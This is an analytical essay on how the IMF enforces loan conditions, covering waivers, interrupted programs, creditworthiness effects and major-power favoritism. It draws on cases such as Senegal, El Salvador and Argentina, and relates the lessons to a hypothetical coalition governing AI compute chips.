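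Senegal and the IMF reached a staff-level agreement on 1 September 2026 for a three-year loan of $2.2 billion. The agreement requires Senegal to seek a restructuring of its debt and to take further corrective steps in support of its waiver request. The Fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, discussed the case on 14 October. allAfrica's *Senegal* (2026) reports that the country first had to clarify the terms of a settlement with its creditors. In mid-November the loan still lacked Board approval. *IMF Says Senegal Must Finish Budget for Loan* (Ncube, 2026) reports that the Fund wanted a completed budget framework, fixes for the problems behind the hidden debt, and financing from other partners.

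An IMF assessment published in September found continuing weaknesses in the coverage and reliability of Senegal's fiscal data, according to XOL Africa's *IMF flags gaps in Senegal’s economic statistics* (2026).

Critics blame the Fund as well as the old government. The Bretton Woods Project's *Senegal's hidden debt sparks questions about IMF's oversight* (2025) pointed out that the Fund had worked closely with Senegal since 2019 and still missed the debt. The IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions on Senegal* responds that the Fund relies on data from governments and is considering how to strengthen its checks. This is a fair description of how the Fund works, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the lender of every hidden loan also had records. A compute coalition that relied on members' own chip inventories would have the same weakness. It could start by comparing those inventories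 with sellers' shipping records.

The penalty also fell mostly on the government that disclosed the debt, which has gone about two years without new Fund lending, rather than on the one that hid it, which had already left office. Some of this was unavoidable, because the Fund can't lend to a country whose debt is unsustainable, whoever reveals it. But after seeing what happened to Senegal, another new government that finds false accounts might keep quiet. A coalition could encourage disclosure by promising in advance that a member that reports its own breach will face a shorter suspension than one that waits for somebody else to find it.

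## Deciding what to do when a condition is missed

Borrowers often miss conditions, but the Fund rarely ends the loan as a result. It has several milder options, most of which delay an instalment rather than cancel it.

### From a waiver to a lapsed program

| Response, from mildest to most severe | What happens to the instalment |
|---|---|
| Complete the review with a waiver | The Board releases it now |
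| Change the condition for later test dates | The Board releases it now, but the next test is different |
| Require corrective steps first | The Board releases it once the government has taken them |
| Delay the review | The borrower waits until the two sides agree |
| Combine late reviews | The borrower waits longer, then draws the money for both reviews together |
| Let the program lapse | The borrower never receives it |

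The Board can use several of these at once. Ecuador's fifth review came with requests for waivers and for changes to the criteria, according to the IMF's *Ecuador* (2026). In the IMF's *Honduras* (2026), two combined reviews came with requests for a waiver and a loan extension.

A waiver excuses only a past miss, so if the target was based on a bad forecast, the government will probably miss it again six months later unless the Board changes the target too. The new target can also be stricter, for example when the economy has worsened and the government needs to save more.

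Refusals are harder to see than waivers. Reinsberg, Kentikelenis and Stubbs (2018) explain in *Unimplementable by design* that the Board has to approve each waiver, which leaves a record. But when a government has strayed too far from the loan's conditions, staff often don't send the review to the Board. Payments stop while the two sides renegotiate, and if they never agree, the loan expires before all the money is paid out.

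### The test for a waiver

Under the IMF's guidelines, the Board can waive a missed performance criterion only if it is satisfied that the program will still succeed, either because of "the minor or temporary nature of the nonobservance" or because the government has taken corrective action.

A government that missed its target because of a war must meet the same test for a waiver as one that overspent before an election, because bad luck isn't one of the grounds. The test doesn't limit the number of waivers, but a government that keeps missing the same target will struggle to show that the problem is temporary.

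The guidelines refer to corrective actions "taken", which seems to rule out promises. In practice, though, the Board has granted some waivers because a delayed reform was under way.

A government that receives a waiver must still pass the review, which covers its plans as well as its record. Under the IMF's *Establishment of General Policy to Condition Waiver Decisions*, a waiver holds only if the data the government supplied about the missed criterion were accurate. A government that reports a small miss to hide a large one therefore risks losing the waiver.

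### Why combined reviews need a catch-up rule

When reviews have fallen behind, the Board can complete two together. The IMF's 2024 guidance mainly requires that the program be on track for the most recent review and that the government have done enough to offset what it missed in the earlier ones. Sri Lanka received two full instalments this way in May 2026.

This saves everyone time, but it can also make skipping a stage attractive. In the earlier example, a member receives 100 per stage, gives up 30 to comply, and values anything one stage away at 0.95 of its worth today. If the member ignores the rules for one stage, and the provider withholds the 100 but releases it with the next instalment, the member loses 5 by waiting. It tops that by saving 30 on compliance, for a net gain of 25.

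The result changes if the member has to do the missed work one stage late. That work costs it 28.5 in today's terms, so skipping the stage leaves it 3.5 worse off than complying on time. The member prefers complying on time only if it expects to make up at least 88 percent of what it skipped.

A parliament that misses the deadline for a tax law can still pass it later, but a member of a compute coalition that stopped checking exports for six months can't go back and stop the chips that left during that time. When a member misses a duty like this, the coalition would do better to cancel all or part of an instalment than to postpone it.

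### El Salvador's Bitcoin conditions

El Salvador's current loan has involved most of these responses. The IMF approved it in February 2025, for SDR 1.03 billion (about $1.4 billion) over 40 months, and released $113 million immediately (IMF, 2025). El Salvador had made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021, and its government had built up Bitcoin holdings. IMF staff saw a risk of price swings and security breaches.

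One continuous performance criterion barred the public sector from voluntarily accumulating Bitcoin, and a second barred it from issuing or guaranteeing debt or digital tokens linked to Bitcoin. Structural benchmarks required the government, among other things, to give IMF staff a signed list of all its Bitcoin wallets and adopt a plan to withdraw from Chivo, a state-run payment app, by the end of July 2025. Staff tracked the holdings with these signed statements and a tool that reported daily changes.

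The first review went well overall, but the government missed two criteria. According to the IMF's *2025 Article IV Consultation, First Review Under the Extended Fund Facility* (2025), it ran a primary surplus of $209 million in the first quarter, above the required minimum of $180 million.

One was the ban on accumulating Bitcoin, which the government had breached without choosing to buy any. The program measured the public sector's Bitcoin after subtracting what Chivo held for its customers. When customers' balances fell and Chivo didn't sell the same amount, the government's net holdings rose. These breaches were brief and never exceeded 1 percent of total public holdings. The government had also exceeded its borrowing ceiling because it had issued some debt early.

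The request for a waiver on Bitcoin relied mainly on the breach being minor, though the government also had to create a buffer against further breaches as a prior action. The request for a waiver on borrowing relied on corrective action, since the government had bought back $132 million of its debt by 9 June. Staff also proposed later deadlines for several reforms, including a law on financial stability. The IMF (2025) announced that the Board completed the review on 27 June 2025 and released another $118 million, bringing the total released to $231 million.

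The next payment came 15 months later. In December the IMF (2025) said the two sides were still negotiating the second review. At the end of March 2026 El Salvador owed the IMF SDR 172.32 million, the same amount it had drawn by the first review. In September staff and the government reached an agreement that covered both the second and third reviews, subject to prior actions. Teletica's *FMI libera $138 millones a El Salvador tras revisar su programa* (2026) reported that the Board had completed both reviews and released about $138 million by 2 October.

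Bitcoin was again the most closely watched issue because the government's holdings had kept growing. The Fund accepted that private donations had paid for the additions, according to B360's *IMF backs $140m payout to El Salvador, satisfied on bitcoin* (2026). The Fund said the government had documented this and had used no public funds to accumulate Bitcoin since the first review, according to The Block's *El Salvador has not used public funds to accumulate bitcoin since June* (2026).

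That explains who paid, but only partly answers the Fund's original concern. A donated bitcoin costs taxpayers nothing, but it still increases the government's holdings and its exposure to a fall in the price. In June 2025 the Board's directors had stressed that the public sector should not increase its overall holdings, and the government had said it was committed to keeping them unchanged.

A compute coalition could easily leave the same gap. If it limits how many chips a member's government may buy, a friendly company or another state could supply more for free. A limit on the total number of chips in the country, whoever paid for them, would be harder to get around.

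The government also got more time for a costly reform. In 2025 the program set a February 2026 benchmark for pension reform. Diario Co Latino's *FMI habilita desembolso de $138 millones para El Salvador* (2026) gives February 2027 as the reform's effective date.

These delays are hard to blame on a weak economy. Staff had expected growth of 2.5 percent in 2025, but by December they projected around 4 percent, and the forecast for 2026 was 4.5 percent. Strong growth probably also made the government less worried about a late payment.

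The Fund can still withhold roughly three quarters of the loan. Nearly halfway through, it has released about $369 million, because it scheduled the larger payments for later. The program was also meant to bring in money from other lenders, for a total package of more than $3.5 billion, so the Fund's approval may matter more to El Salvador than any single instalment.

### How common waivers are

The IMF's *Review of the 2002 Conditionality Guidelines* (2005) found that the Board had waived 40 to 50 percent of structural performance criteria, compared with 10 to 20 percent of quantitative ones. The Fund had expected the structural rate to fall once it limited conditions to critical measures, but the rate didn't fall. A background paper published with the review gives the details.

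| Share of structural performance criteria, by year the loan was approved (%) | 1995–97 | 1998–2000 | 2001–03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waived, general loans | 35 | 44 | 50 |
| Waived, low-income loans | 42 | 40 | 42 |
| Never carried out, general loans | 26 | 20 | 15 |
| Never carried out, low-income loans | 20 | 23 | 14 |

These waiver rates cover only criteria tested at reviews that the Board completed, and they exclude continuous criteria. The samples are also small. The Fund approved 60 loans in 2001–03, averaging five structural performance criteria each, and staff warned that the changes were often not statistically significant.

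Reinsberg and colleagues built a dataset of conditions in Fund programs from 1980 to 2009, using governments' letters of intent, staff reports and Board papers. The share of structural conditions that the Board waived rose from about 5 percent in the mid-1980s to about 30 percent in the mid-2000s. The share waived mostly stayed below 5 percent for conditions on budgets, money and other matters of short-term stability.

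Their rates are lower than the Fund's partly because they divide waivers by all the binding conditions that originally applied, including prior actions, which the Board rarely excuses. Their total probably also includes conditions from reviews that never took place, for which no government could have received a waiver. The choice of denominator matters less for the trend. The rise isn't simply a result of programs having more conditions, because they measure waivers as a share of conditions.

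Neither dataset goes past 2009, when the Fund abolished structural performance criteria. A present-day waiver rate wouldn't be comparable because it would leave out the reforms that governments missed most often. Recent reviews of Sri Lanka, Ecuador, Honduras and El Salvador show that governments still regularly ask for waivers, but four countries are too few to estimate how often the Board grants them.

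### Do waivers repair a program or weaken it?

When the IMF and a country agree on a program, neither can foresee everything that might happen to an economy in crisis. On one view, waivers let the two sides settle on what they would have agreed to if they had known more. Serbia, for example, had committed to raise electricity prices by 20 percent. It instead raised them by 15 percent and made the industry more efficient, which together brought in as much cash. Refusing to pay would have punished Serbia for reaching the same result another way.

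On the other view, governments notice that the Fund usually forgives them, so they promise more than they intend to do. IMF staff warned in 2005 that high waiver rates could encourage overambitious targets and make a program a weaker signal of a government's commitment. They also noted that some programs, such as Romania's, had set "prior actions" in advance for later reviews, although the Fund's guidance ruled out using the term this way. Staff thought programs might have done this because prior actions seemed harder to waive. If so, people inside the Fund already regarded performance criteria as less than strictly binding.

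Reinsberg and colleagues put much of the blame on how the Fund designs programs. Each of its departments wants its own reforms included, and none has to consider the total burden on the government. The program ends up with more conditions than the country can meet. When the Board later waives some of them to keep the program going, it is correcting a problem that the Fund created.

Some evidence helps separate these explanations. If waivers mainly repair programs, governments should eventually carry out most of the reforms that the Board excused. They did so for only about a quarter of the waived structural criteria in general loans approved in 1995–97, but for about 70 percent in those approved in 2001–03. The share of performance criteria that the Fund waived but then turned into prior actions also rose, from 3 to 14 percent.

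This suggests that the Fund often gave governments more time rather than giving up on the reforms. But the figures also count reforms that governments completed in a reduced form, so they may overstate how much governments delivered.

The evidence that shocks cause waivers is weaker. Reinsberg and colleagues found that programs with more conditions had a larger share of them waived, even after accounting for unexpected shocks, the country's starting position and the features of the loan. This doesn't prove that long lists of conditions cause failure, because the Fund tends to ask more of governments with poor records, as it does with prior actions.

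The Board waived structural criteria much more often than numerical ones, which also suggests that shocks weren't the main cause of waivers. A fall in export prices can directly push a country below its reserves target, but it doesn't usually stop a ministry from drafting a law. Adjusters may explain some of the difference, because they automatically lower certain numerical targets. Unrealistic deadlines probably explain some of it too. In a survey for an earlier Fund review, 40 percent of officials from borrowing countries disagreed that the timetables for reforms were realistic, though only 38 officials responded.

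The best test of whether waivers lead governments to ignore conditions would be to compare borrowers that received a waiver with similar borrowers that the Fund refused. If the first group went on to miss more conditions, the worry would be justified. Neither study makes this comparison, and it would be difficult to make with the Fund's database, which tracks compliance only up to the last completed review. Borrowers that the Fund refuses therefore drop out of the data. A coalition could avoid this problem by still collecting data on members whose shipments it has suspended.

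El Salvador's first Bitcoin waiver excused a small breach caused by how the program measured the government's holdings. The holdings then kept growing by another route, and the Fund paid nothing for 15 months before accepting the government's explanation. Another government could conclude either that the Fund is patient but firm or that it will eventually pay if the explanation is good enough.

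## How often programs break down, and what it costs the borrower

Published failure rates for IMF programs range from about a quarter to two thirds, and much of that range comes from different definitions of failure. El Salvador, for example, received its third payment after a 15-month wait, which some researchers might count as a breakdown and others as a delay.

### Measuring compliance

Early studies typically took a borrower drawing less than 75 percent of its loan as a sign that it hadn't carried out the program. Sri Lanka has now drawn 89 percent of its loan, so it would pass this test, even though the Board had to grant three waivers for the latest payment. A borrower can draw the whole loan with conditions unmet if the Board keeps granting waivers.

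A low share can mislead too. A government may stop drawing because the economy has recovered and it would rather not take on more debt. Other governments treat the loan as precautionary from the start, as insurance they will draw on only if a crisis comes, so zero percent is a good result for them.

The share of conditions met looks like a more direct measure. The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) examined 133 programs active at some point between September 2011 and the end of 2017. Governments met around 90 percent of quantitative performance criteria and carried out about 80 percent of structural conditions, some of them late.

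But these rates come from the database that stops at the last completed review, so a program drops out of the figures when it fails. Suppose two governments each agree to ten reviews, with ten conditions per review. The first completes every review and meets 90 of its 100 conditions. The second completes two reviews, meets 18 of 20 conditions, and then abandons the program. The database shows 108 of 120 conditions met, or 90 percent. If the second government's other 80 conditions count as missed, the rate is 54 percent.

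Something like this seems to have happened in practice. The rates for 2011–17 were about the same as in the Fund's previous sample, from 2002 to 2011, but significantly more programs went off track, some of them quickly.

Reinsberg and colleagues used dates instead, counting a program as interrupted if the Board completed a review more than 90 days late for a stand-by loan, or more than 180 days late for longer loans such as Sri Lanka's and El Salvador's. If the Board never completed the review, they counted the interruption as permanent, unless the Fund soon replaced the program with another. This rule excludes Sri Lanka's two-month wait for its eighth instalment but probably includes El Salvador's 15-month wait. On the usual six-month cycle, El Salvador's second review was due around the end of 2025, and the Board completed it about nine months later.

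This measure is less likely to mislead than the other two, but it's crude. A review can run late because of paperwork or a change of leadership. A borrower that misses only its last review counts as a permanent failure, just like one whose program collapses after the first payment. These failures could include a few countries that had recovered and didn't bother to finish, which is the same flaw that makes the share drawn unreliable.

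### More than a third of programs never resume

The first count covered 668 programs that the Fund approved from 1980 to 2009. *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, by Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, later extended the count to 2015.

| | 1980–2009 | 1980–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 668 | 763 |
| Interrupted at least once | 371 (56%) | 512 (67%) |
| Interrupted and never resumed | 241 (36%) | 291 (38%) |
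| Interrupted, but only temporarily | 130 (19%) | 221 (29%) |

The longer period adds 95 programs but 141 interruptions. Even if every program in the extra years had stalled, that would not explain the increase, so the researchers must also have changed the record for earlier years. They don't say how. Both studies used the same rule for what counts as late. Most of the increase is in programs that stalled and then resumed, so better information on review dates may have revealed delays the researchers had missed. The two counts may also cover slightly different sets of programs, since the first excluded any that could not be interrupted, such as those with no conditions.

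Either way, the share of programs that never resumed was nearly the same, at a little over a third, and it is probably the best single figure to use. Ivanova, Mayer and colleagues studied a much shorter period for the IMF in 2001 and reported rates consistent with the first count. The economists Mussa and Savastano had also noted in 2000 that interruptions were common.

### Are programs "unimplementable by design"?

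Reinsberg and colleagues argue that many programs fail because they have more conditions than even a well-intentioned government could meet. They blame waivers on the same problem. One Indonesian loan came with 117 conditions, and the IMF's historian later said nobody had expected the country to fulfill them all. Governments sign anyway because they need the money and expect waivers.

If this is right, programs with more conditions should fail more often, and they do. But the Fund also tends to set more conditions for governments with poor records. To separate the two effects, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which isolates differences in the number of conditions that are unrelated to a government's commitment. They multiplied the number of countries in Fund programs each year by the average number of conditions each country received over the whole period. In effect, they tested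 whether, when more countries were in programs, the gap in failure rates widened between countries that usually get many conditions and those that usually get few.

In the simple comparison, one additional standard deviation of conditions (roughly, a typical difference between programs) was associated with an increase of at least 2.4 percent in the likelihood of permanent interruption. With the instrument, the increase was at least 11.5 percent. If these are percentage points, as seems likely, the average risk of 36 percent would rise to about 38 percent on the first estimate and 48 percent on the second.

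The larger estimate assumes that nothing else widens the gap between the two groups in busy years. A global recession might, since it sends more countries to the Fund and could hit those with long lists of conditions hardest. The researchers think this kind of problem is highly unlikely. They also compared programs within each country, and those with more conditions still failed more often. That result is harder to dismiss, because lasting features of a country, such as weak institutions, can't explain why one of its programs failed and another didn't.

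In their later study, Reinsberg and colleagues separated structural conditions from numerical targets for budgets, money and exchange rates. Only the structural conditions raised the risk of interruption, especially those requiring public sector reform, privatization, or the removal of price controls or subsidies. Interrupted programs averaged 0.32 privatization conditions in their first year, compared with 0.15 in the others. They also had slightly more conditions on fiscal policy, 3.4 against 3.0, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

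The model predicts a 40.4 percent chance of interruption for a program with no binding structural conditions in its first year, and 88.8 percent for one with 43, the most in the sample. Few programs have close to that many. The lower figure is more useful because it implies that the Fund could drop every binding structural condition and about two programs in five would still be interrupted.

Softer conditions, such as structural benchmarks and indicative targets, seem to do less harm. Adding them to the analysis in the first study didn't change the result, and where they had a measurable effect of their own, they were associated with fewer failures. This gives some support to the Fund's 2009 decision to stop using performance criteria for reforms. But by 2014 the number of structural conditions had returned to its mid-2000s level.

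There is weaker evidence that bargaining between the Fund's departments produces these long lists, because outsiders can't observe it directly. The researchers did find that the link between conditions and failure held only for loans that took longer than the median time to reach the Board. They interpret these as routine loans that management hadn't looked at closely. The finding fits their account, but the Fund may just be more forgiving toward borrowers whose loans it rushes.

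### Or do governments lack support at home?

The older explanation is that governments agree to reforms and then can't or won't carry them out. In a 1999 study for the IMF, Mecagni examined 51 interruptions in 36 programs for low-income countries between 1986 and 1994. In 33 cases, the government had not kept to the agreed policies. In ten, the government had broken down, and in the other eight, the government and the Fund disagreed about future reforms. He traced the policy lapses to political events, economic shocks and natural disasters rather than to how the Fund had designed or monitored the programs.

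IMF staff gave a similar explanation in the 2018 review. They thought the fall in completion rates was a sign that governments' commitment to their programs, which the Fund calls "ownership", had weakened as the reforms became politically harder.

Reinsberg and colleagues tested this with measures of democracy, checks on the executive, government ideology, state capacity, elections and civil war. None significantly predicted permanent interruption. Countries whose programs had failed in the previous five years were also not significantly more likely to see another fail, which is surprising if programs fail because some governments aren't serious about them. Economic measures were better predictors, with programs failing more often in countries with low or falling reserves.

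This is weaker evidence against the domestic explanation than it looks. No index measures whether a finance minister can win over the cabinet, and the researchers acknowledge that their data leave out political will. The Fund also seems to adjust in advance. It gave fewer conditions to countries where more groups could block a reform, so programs there may break down at an ordinary rate only because they were easier. In one version of the later study, countries with more corruption had significantly more interruptions, although the link weakened once the researchers added all their other measures.

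All the models also fit the data poorly, so most of what determines whether a program survives is something the researchers didn't measure. Domestic politics could account for much of it.

Long lists of conditions probably cause some failures, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the main cause. This explanation also overlaps with the political one, because a government that takes on several reforms at once makes several sets of opponents. Privatization threatens managers and workers at state companies, and ending food subsidies raises prices for people in cities right away, while any benefits come years later. If the program then broke down, Mecagni would have classed it as a political event, and Reinsberg and colleagues would class it as a design failure.

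A compute coalition that wants its agreements to last could therefore consider who loses from each condition as well as how many conditions it sets. A reporting rule for a handful of data centers creates few opponents, while a ban on re-exporting chips could end a profitable trade.

### What happens to a country's credit

When a program stops, the borrower loses the remaining instalments. It may also lose the confidence of other lenders, who often treat a Fund program as an endorsement of a government's policies.

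Reinsberg and colleagues measured this with the Institutional Investor rating, which scores a country's creditworthiness out of 100. They took the change in the rating from the start of a program to its end, or to the year of the interruption if the program was interrupted. They controlled for the initial rating, the year, and the length and size of the loan.

Across 520 programs, permanent interruption was associated with a rating about 1.76 points lower. The gap was 1.55 points when each country was compared only with itself. The estimated drop is about 27 percent of a standard deviation, which is noticeable but not dramatic.

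The drop after temporary interruptions was 0.36 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers conclude that markets don't penalize a program that gets back on track. They may be right, but the estimate comes from 312 programs, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about 1.9 points to a rise of about 1.2, which doesn't rule out a loss as large as the one from permanent failure.

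The comparison has other weaknesses. Whatever stops a program, such as the government collapsing or reserves running out, would probably hurt the country's rating anyway. Timing may also exaggerate the gap, because a country that finishes a three-year program has three years to improve its rating, while one that stalls after a year has only one.

The researchers then examined monthly data from 30 emerging economies on bond spreads, the extra interest a government pays compared with the United States. Spreads rose by 0.030 more than usual in the month after a review became overdue, a result that barely passes the loosest conventional test of statistical significance. The paper doesn't give the unit. If it's percentage points, the cost is only about $300,000 a year on $1 billion of new borrowing. Permanent interruptions had a clearer effect, but it soon faded.

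Earlier studies disagree about whether capital flows fall after a suspension. Edwards (2005) found that foreign investment in stocks and bonds fell after suspensions in a sample of 106 developing countries. Bird and Rowlands (2002) found no significant effect on capital flows, but they identified suspensions by how much of its loan a country had drawn, so they may have counted some countries that stopped drawing because they had recovered. Investors would have no reason to avoid those countries, and including them would lead the study to underestimate the harm to the rest.

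### Why other lenders can matter more than the instalment

These average effects are small, but a government may still fear losing its program, partly because other loans can depend on it. The Fund usually supplies only a fraction of what a borrower needs, and in Sri Lanka it covers about an eighth of the gap. IMF staff found that programs in low-income countries typically planned for more money from other official lenders than from the Fund. Some regional funds require a country to have an IMF program before they will lend to it.

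If Sri Lanka's program had collapsed before the latest payment of $340 million, the government would have lost a loan that it would have had to repay, so the damage would have been less than $340 million. A collapse could also have affected the $1.5 billion of bonds that IMF staff expect the government to sell in 2027. If nervous investors demanded one percentage point more in interest, that would cost the government a bearable $15 million a year. If they refused to buy at all, it would be short of the full $1.5 billion.

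Most of the danger therefore lies in losing access to funding, which average bond spreads measure poorly. Spreads exist only for governments whose bonds investors trade, which leaves out many of the poorest borrowers. For those borrowers, the bigger risk is that donors and development banks hold back their own payments when the Fund does.

Bondholders and development banks wait for the Fund's verdict, which gives it more leverage than its own money would. A compute coalition would start without this advantage. If it suspended a shipment, the member would lose only the chips. The coalition might gain similar influence over time if companies that build data centers came to rely on its reviews when choosing where to invest.

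### The cycle of return

Between 1980 and 2015 the average borrower had six programs. Only 10 percent of programs went to first-time borrowers, and Kenya, Malawi, Mauritania and Senegal had 13 each. Reinsberg and colleagues describe this as a dependency trap, in which the Fund asks for structural reforms that the government can't deliver, and the program stops. Investors lose confidence, private loans become more expensive, and the government has to return to the Fund. By then its economy is weaker, so the Fund sets more conditions.

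They have evidence that conditions lead to interruptions, and some evidence that interruptions lead to lost confidence. They didn't test the last step, relying instead on earlier research that found countries facing higher borrowing costs were more likely to return to the Fund. A direct test would check whether countries with failed programs return sooner than similar countries that completed theirs. Without one, it's just as plausible that the same weakness, such as dependence on a single export, causes both the failed program and the next loan request. If investors' reactions are as small and brief as they appear in the bond data, they seem unlikely to drive the whole cycle.

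Going back to the Fund isn't always a sign of failure either. IMF staff expect low-income countries to borrow repeatedly, because their payments problems last longer than one loan. Of 52 programs in the 2018 review, mostly with better-off countries, 19 were followed by another within two years. In 12 of these follow-up programs, the country needed little or no money and mainly wanted the Fund's endorsement, as Ghana does now. Only seven countries drew on a new loan.

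### Restarting a stalled program

If the two sides can agree on what went wrong, they can revise the schedule and carry on, as El Salvador did. If the program has lapsed or the Fund no longer trusts the government's figures, the country usually needs a new loan, which Senegal is trying to get.

Governments that aren't ready for either can ask for a staff-monitored program, in which they agree on targets with IMF staff, who check the results, but the Fund lends nothing. The aim is to build a record of keeping promises that can support a later request for money. In 2019 the Board's directors encouraged staff to use these programs more often after a breakdown, so that staff keep monitoring the budget while the government builds support for delayed reforms. The directors also wanted to remove the stigma, since a government that accepts monitoring without money more or less admits that its last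 program failed.

Under a staff-monitored program, a government bears the costs of compliance now in return for payments it may get later. In the earlier example, where complying costs 30 per stage and each instalment is 100, two stages of unpaid compliance cost the member 58.5 in today's terms. If only one paid stage follows, it is worth 63.2, net of the cost of complying. The member would barely gain from accepting, and would have even less reason to accept if it could profit from breaking the rules. If four paid stages follow, they are worth 234, which gives the member a good reason to accept.

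So a probation period works best early in an agreement, while the provider still has plenty left to give. Near the end, the provider would have to shorten the probation or offer something new. It is less clear how well staff-monitored programs work. Reinsberg and colleagues noted that there is little research on what restarts a stalled program.

### How the Fund rates its own programs

In the 2018 review, IMF staff judged that three quarters of programs had achieved at least some success. This is compatible with a third of programs never resuming, because the two figures cover different periods and the staff's figure includes programs they rated only partially successful. Staff also based their ratings on how the economy fared. For better-off countries, they asked whether the country still needed Fund money afterwards and whether it had become less vulnerable. For low-income countries, they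 used separate measures suited to slower progress. A country could do reasonably well on these tests without finishing its program, although those that finished did better.

The rating also doesn't show what the programs caused, because staff compared results with the programs' goals, not with what would have happened without a loan. Staff were also assessing their own institution's work, though they did find that growth forecasts had often been too optimistic. They also found that programs with more realistic forecasts succeeded more often.

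The Fund's Board concluded a newer review on 14 September 2026, according to Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable*. The review centers on 132 programs that the Board approved between 2018 and 2024, according to the IMF's *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025), a staff presentation to civil society groups. The Fund found that its lending had responded quickly to the pandemic and later shocks. Countries that acted early and kept going rebuilt their reserves, while repeated shocks and failures to carry out policies kept others from recovering. Channel Africa's report gives no success rate to compare with the earlier three quarters.

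Several of the changes address problems the research had identified. Staff are to avoid excessive conditions, take account of what each government can manage, and plan for things going wrong. The Fund will also try out a strategy for prioritizing structural reforms and spreading them over time, and will assess programs more systematically when they end. It plans to start with new guidance and pilots, so it will be years before anyone can tell whether fewer programs break down. There is reason for caution, since the Fund's earlier attempts to shorten the lists of conditions had little lasting effect.

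The most disputed part is front-loaded adjustment, in which the government makes its spending cuts or tax increases early. (In a front-loaded loan, by contrast, the Fund pays early.) Most directors supported early adjustment where it was necessary and feasible, but several warned against recommending it as a general rule, especially for poor or fragile states. In the charity Oxfam's *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era"* (2026), Oxfam adviser Nabil Abdo called the approach "failed shock therapy" that leaves ordinary people to pay.

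Early adjustment helps a lender, since a government that has already done the painful part has less to gain by quitting. But sudden cuts also give opponents a reason to unite while the program is still new. If weak support at home causes as many failures as the older studies suggest, front-loaded adjustment could cause more programs to break down in their first year.

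## Why the lender often pays anyway

A government tempted to skip a reform has to guess how the Fund will respond. More than a third of programs break down and never resume, so no borrower can be sure the Fund will forgive a missed reform. But many programs that break down do resume, and a government with good reason to expect payments to restart soon has less to fear from missing a target.

The lender's interests change once the borrower has broken its promise. The lender loses little by making a strict threat beforehand, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, but carrying it out means refusing money to a country in trouble. Economists call this change in incentives a time consistency problem. The Fund still has a reason to follow through, since other borrowers are watching, but that benefit is spread over many future loans, while the harm from refusing is immediate.

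The earlier example shows how much the expected wait matters. In it, a member gains 70 from each instalment after costs, and values a benefit one stage away at 0.95 of its worth today. The member can gain 150 by breaking a rule once, just after collecting an instalment. The provider then cancels the instalments for some number of stages before letting the member back in.

| Length of suspension | What the member loses, in today's terms | Does it break the rule to gain 150? |
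|---|---|---|
| One stage (six months) | 66.5 | Yes |
| Two stages | 129.7 | Yes |
| Three stages | 189.7 | No |
| Four stages (two years) | 246.7 | No |

If the member doubts that the provider will follow through, the threat weakens, just as it would if the suspension were shorter. Suppose the provider threatens a four-stage suspension and the member thinks there is an even chance that nothing will happen. The member's expected loss is then only 123, so it breaks the rule. The member complies only if it thinks the full suspension is at least 61 percent likely.

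### Friends of powerful shareholders

The Fund's largest shareholders are governments with allies, military bases and trade interests. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, Stone (2004) tested whether those interests affect enforcement, using monthly data on 53 countries from 1990 to 2000. He measured how long each country went without access to Fund money after its program went off track.

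He studied the length of the wait because the Fund usually stops payments automatically when a government misses a performance criterion. The Board exercises discretion later, when it decides whether to resume payments and can soften the terms. Consistent with this, falling reserves helped predict when programs stopped, but none of his measures of compliance predicted when they restarted.

Ties to major powers did predict it, even after he accounted for economic policy, domestic politics and the size of each country's quota.

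| Tie to a major power | Best estimate of the effect on the wait | Range at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most US aid, compared with least | Under 6 months instead of almost 24 | At least 4.7 months shorter |
| Membership of the CFA franc zone, whose currency France guarantees | Almost 17 months shorter | At least 6 months shorter |
| Membership of the Commonwealth | About a year shorter | Two weeks to two years shorter |
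| Voting most like France at the UN, compared with least | – | More than 7 months shorter |

The figure for US aid needs care because the top of the scale is Egypt, which received about $2 billion a year in the early 1990s, while the average was $32 million. A more typical difference in aid (one standard deviation) shortened the wait by anywhere from less than one month to 3.5 months. So for most African countries, belonging to the franc zone probably mattered more than US aid.

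Stone's findings on US aid are evidence against the idea that friends of the major powers got back on track sooner because they ran better policies. Better policies should also have kept their programs going longer without stopping, but programs in countries that received more US aid stopped sooner. A country with no US aid kept its good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did when its aid was highest. The example above predicts this, since a borrower that expects a short suspension has less reason to avoid one. For countries close to France or Britain, the data on how often programs stopped were too imprecise to tell either way.

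In 1986, the economist Roland Vaubel offered a different explanation for weak enforcement. He argued that the Fund's staff like to lend because lending justifies their budget, and that shareholders don't supervise them closely enough. If he were right, enforcement would be strictest in the countries that shareholders care about most, but in Africa it was weakest in those countries. His explanation and Stone's also call for opposite reforms, because closer supervision by shareholders would strengthen enforcement if Vaubel is right and weaken it if Stone is.

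Politics also affects who gets a loan and on what terms. Countries with a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, whose votes the major powers may want, need fewer negotiations to get a loan. Steinwand and Stone's review of the quantitative research, *The International Monetary Fund* (2007), found signs of major-power influence at every stage, from joining a program to enforcement. Stone coauthored the review, so it isn't fully independent support for his own findings.

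*Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a more recent review from Boston University's center on global development policy, summarizes 21 recent peer-reviewed studies and the Fund's own research. It concludes that countries aligned with Western shareholders are more likely to get loans, and with less stringent conditions. That makes favoritism harder to spot later, because a government that starts with easy conditions needs fewer waivers.

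### Argentina's two loans

Argentina is the Fund's largest debtor. The Fund approved a record loan for it in June 2018, and by the end of 2019 Argentina owed $44.1 billion, according to the IMF's *Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026). The Fund had stopped paying out the loan by then and never paid the rest. Argentina still owed $40.6 billion at the end of 2024, partly because the Fund kept lending to it as old debts fell due. In 2024 the Fund lent Argentina $5.4 billion, while Argentina repaid $4.5 billion of principal.

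In April 2025 the IMF (2025) approved another $20 billion for Argentina over four years and released $12 billion of it immediately. There was a case for a large first payment, because Argentina was loosening its currency controls and had few reserves, but it left little for later. Nine equal instalments would have been SDR 1.7 billion each, but each instalment from the third review onward is SDR 636 million (about $900 million) or slightly less.

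One of the main conditions required Argentina to rebuild its net international reserves, which are the central bank's foreign assets minus certain foreign debts. Argentina missed the first target, set for mid-June 2025. The IMF (2025) still completed the review on 31 July and released about $2 billion, noting that the government had taken steps to bring reserves closer to the target.

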